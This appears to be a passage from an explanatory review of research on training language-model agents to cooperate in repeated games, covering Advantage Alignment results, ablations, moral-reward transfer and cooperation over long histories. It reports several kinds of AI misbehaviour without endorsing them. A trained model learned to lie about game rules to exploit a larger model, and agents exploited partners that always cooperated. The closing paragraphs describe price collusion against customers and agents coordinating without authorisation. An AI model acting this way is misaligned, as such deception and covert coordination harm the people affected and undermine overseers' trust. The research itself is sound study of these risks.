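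The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, in eight runs per game. In the table, the cooperators and defectors in Split No-Comm follow hand-written rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were trained on the sum of rewards and the defectors on individual rewards. The first number in each pair is for the agent named first. The 127.5 is the maximum possible under the game's rules.

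| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two defectors** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| **Two cooperators** | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| **Cooperator and defector** | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment agent and defector** | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator** | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

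The agents cooperated with each other and lost very little to defectors. In one game, an agent responded to a greedy request by asking for more itself, and went back to sharing once its partner did. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, where it is harder to tell whether the partner has cooperated.

Two Advantage Alignment agents in Split No-Comm earned about 86% of the maximum. Two defectors already earn 65%, so the agents captured only 61% of the gain that cooperation makes possible. In Trust-and-Split, they captured 63%.

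These averages combine successful and failed runs. In each of these two games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. In Split No-Comm, if those two runs earned exactly what defectors earn, the other six averaged about 119 points, or 93% of the maximum. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical problems that gradually corrupted the models' language until the models stopped following the required format.

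The agents also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, earning 134 points to the cooperator's 102.7. Reciprocity protects an agent from defectors but gives it no reason to be fair to a partner that never retaliates.

### What made the training work

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version three times. The agent buffer stores earlier versions of the agent, which fill the other seat in half the games. The group baseline compares games with the same random events.

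| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **Without the agent buffer** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **Without the group baseline** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **Without the Advantage Alignment term** | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the extra term, every run became greedy, even though the agents still practised against earlier versions of themselves. The buffer mattered only in Split No-Comm, and the group baseline mattered only in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free messages make the results noisier. The baseline makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has no random events.

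The weight β also had to be chosen carefully. If it was too large, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably avoided greedy play in each game. When they applied the Qwen settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output. The method has therefore worked on only one model family, and only in two-player games.

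Agents have also learned to cooperate without an explicit shaping term. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained with a mixture of learning agents and simple fixed policies learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting against each other.

The paper attributes this to mutual extortion. An agent that meets many kinds of partner has to work out during the game which kind it is facing and adapt. Because the agent adapts, a partner can extort it by cooperating only in exchange for a larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A buffer of an agent's own past versions may be too uniform to start this process, which would explain why the buffer alone didn't help Piche and colleagues' agents.

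### Training against a frozen model

Piche and colleagues also searched for weaknesses by training one player against a frozen opponent, as in the attacks on KataGo. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to win at the larger one's expense, sometimes by lying about the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, also began to do worse after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran this experiment only once because of the cost. Both OpenAI models used a low reasoning setting, and a model that thought for longer might have noticed the lie.

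The same attack failed against the agents trained with Advantage Alignment. In eight runs, the attacker could not earn more than its opponent and learned to cooperate, as one would expect against tit-for-tat. This is good evidence of robustness, but as with KataGo's defences, it covers only the attackers that the researchers trained. Zero-sum games have a well-defined worst case, but Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is hard even to define when interests partly coincide.

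### Moral rewards and other games

Piche and colleagues trained agents for each game separately, so their results don't show whether an agent that learned reciprocity in one game would use it in another. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested this kind of transfer with Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it on a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. The model saw only the previous round, and its main training partner played tit-for-tat. They compared these rewards:

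- the model's own payoff in the game
- a rule-based reward, which subtracted 3 if the model defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and was otherwise zero
- the sum of both players' payoffs, which the paper calls utilitarian and which is a joint reward
- the model's own payoff combined with the penalty from the rule

The model that trained on its own payoff learned to defect, although cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat for a patient player. This is probably because each choice earned only that round's payoff, so the partner's later retaliation didn't reduce the reward for defecting. The model almost never broke the rule when trained on the rule-based reward, and it learned to cooperate when trained on the summed payoffs. Models that had learned to be selfish also became more cooperative when training switched to either moral reward halfway through.

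The researchers then tested the models on four new games, with new names for the actions. The model trained on the rule still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model trained on the sum cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where two defectors get 4 each and two cooperators get 1 each. Defecting maximised the sum in that game, so the model had learned to choose the cooperative action instead of working out which action helps both players most.

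Further tests suggest that it may have learned something even narrower. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original action names, the models still chose the same names, so the selfish model looked moral and the moral ones looked selfish. Reversing the order of both rows and columns in the payoff table had a similar effect. The models behaved much as before when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences. But when the choice was between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone, their answers were closer to random and only leaned in the trained direction.

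*MoralReason* (2025) makes the related criticism that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove generalisation. The swapped names are stronger evidence against generalisation, because there the trained behaviour clearly followed the wrong feature. A larger model might have learned a more general rule from the same rewards.

A model's values are also hard to infer from its moves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on examples from a purely self-interested player. In ultimatum games, where one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it, the model still proposed equal splits. A fair player would do this, but so would a selfish one that expects the other to refuse a lower offer.

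The most encouraging result comes from *Pedagogical Games*, which reports that training on numerical games with moral rewards but no moral language reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. Only repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool, had this effect. Two-player reciprocity games did not, and the games had to match the model's ability. Nearly all other training in this area uses two-player games, so it may teach a kind of cooperation that transfers poorly.

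### Long histories and changing partners

An agent that cooperates with one partner for ten rounds may not keep cooperating over more rounds or with many partners. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models without extra training, varying how many past rounds they could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. But Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated, regardless of how many past rounds they saw.

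Later training by the models' makers seems to strengthen the effect. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model families at different stages, from the pretrained model to versions trained on examples and then on preferences or rewards. In six two-action games, the trained models cooperated less on average as they saw more history, and in six of the seven families the decline was larger than in the pretrained version. Testing whether a model has learned to cooperate with only a single decision can therefore miss the decline completely.

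Stronger reasoning doesn't appear to help either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models were less cooperative in public goods games. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, with or without reasoning. Repeating the game made them cooperate more, but much of this cooperation disappeared when the partners changed. A tit-for-tat player has the same difficulty, since it can't punish someone it won't meet again.

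Contracts and mediators worked best in these tests. A mediator is a third party to which the players can hand over their decisions. A contract sets payments that depend on what the players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the other 3 points. The defector then keeps 2 and the cooperator gets 3, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Like a joint reward, the contract removes the conflict of interest, but it applies to agents already in use and doesn't depend on how they were trained. It requires someone who can enforce the payment.

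### Cooperation with people and cooperation against them

Piche and colleagues' agents played only against programs. A person might send messages that no training partner sent, forgive more often, or give up after one greedy offer. In experiments with Hanabi and Overcooked, agents performed very differently with people than with other programs, even though all the players shared the same goal. In a social dilemma, an agent may also be able to exploit people. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites evidence that ethical constraints can make a model easier for selfish agents to exploit, and a person who behaves decently towards an agent that only reciprocates runs the same risk.

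Agents that cooperate well with each other may also harm people outside the game. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in terms of their own payoffs, but their customers pay more. Tit-for-tat would help the sellers keep prices high, because each could answer a price cut with one of its own. Agents can also coordinate in ways their designers didn't want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents from OpenAI had coordinated with each other without authorisation.
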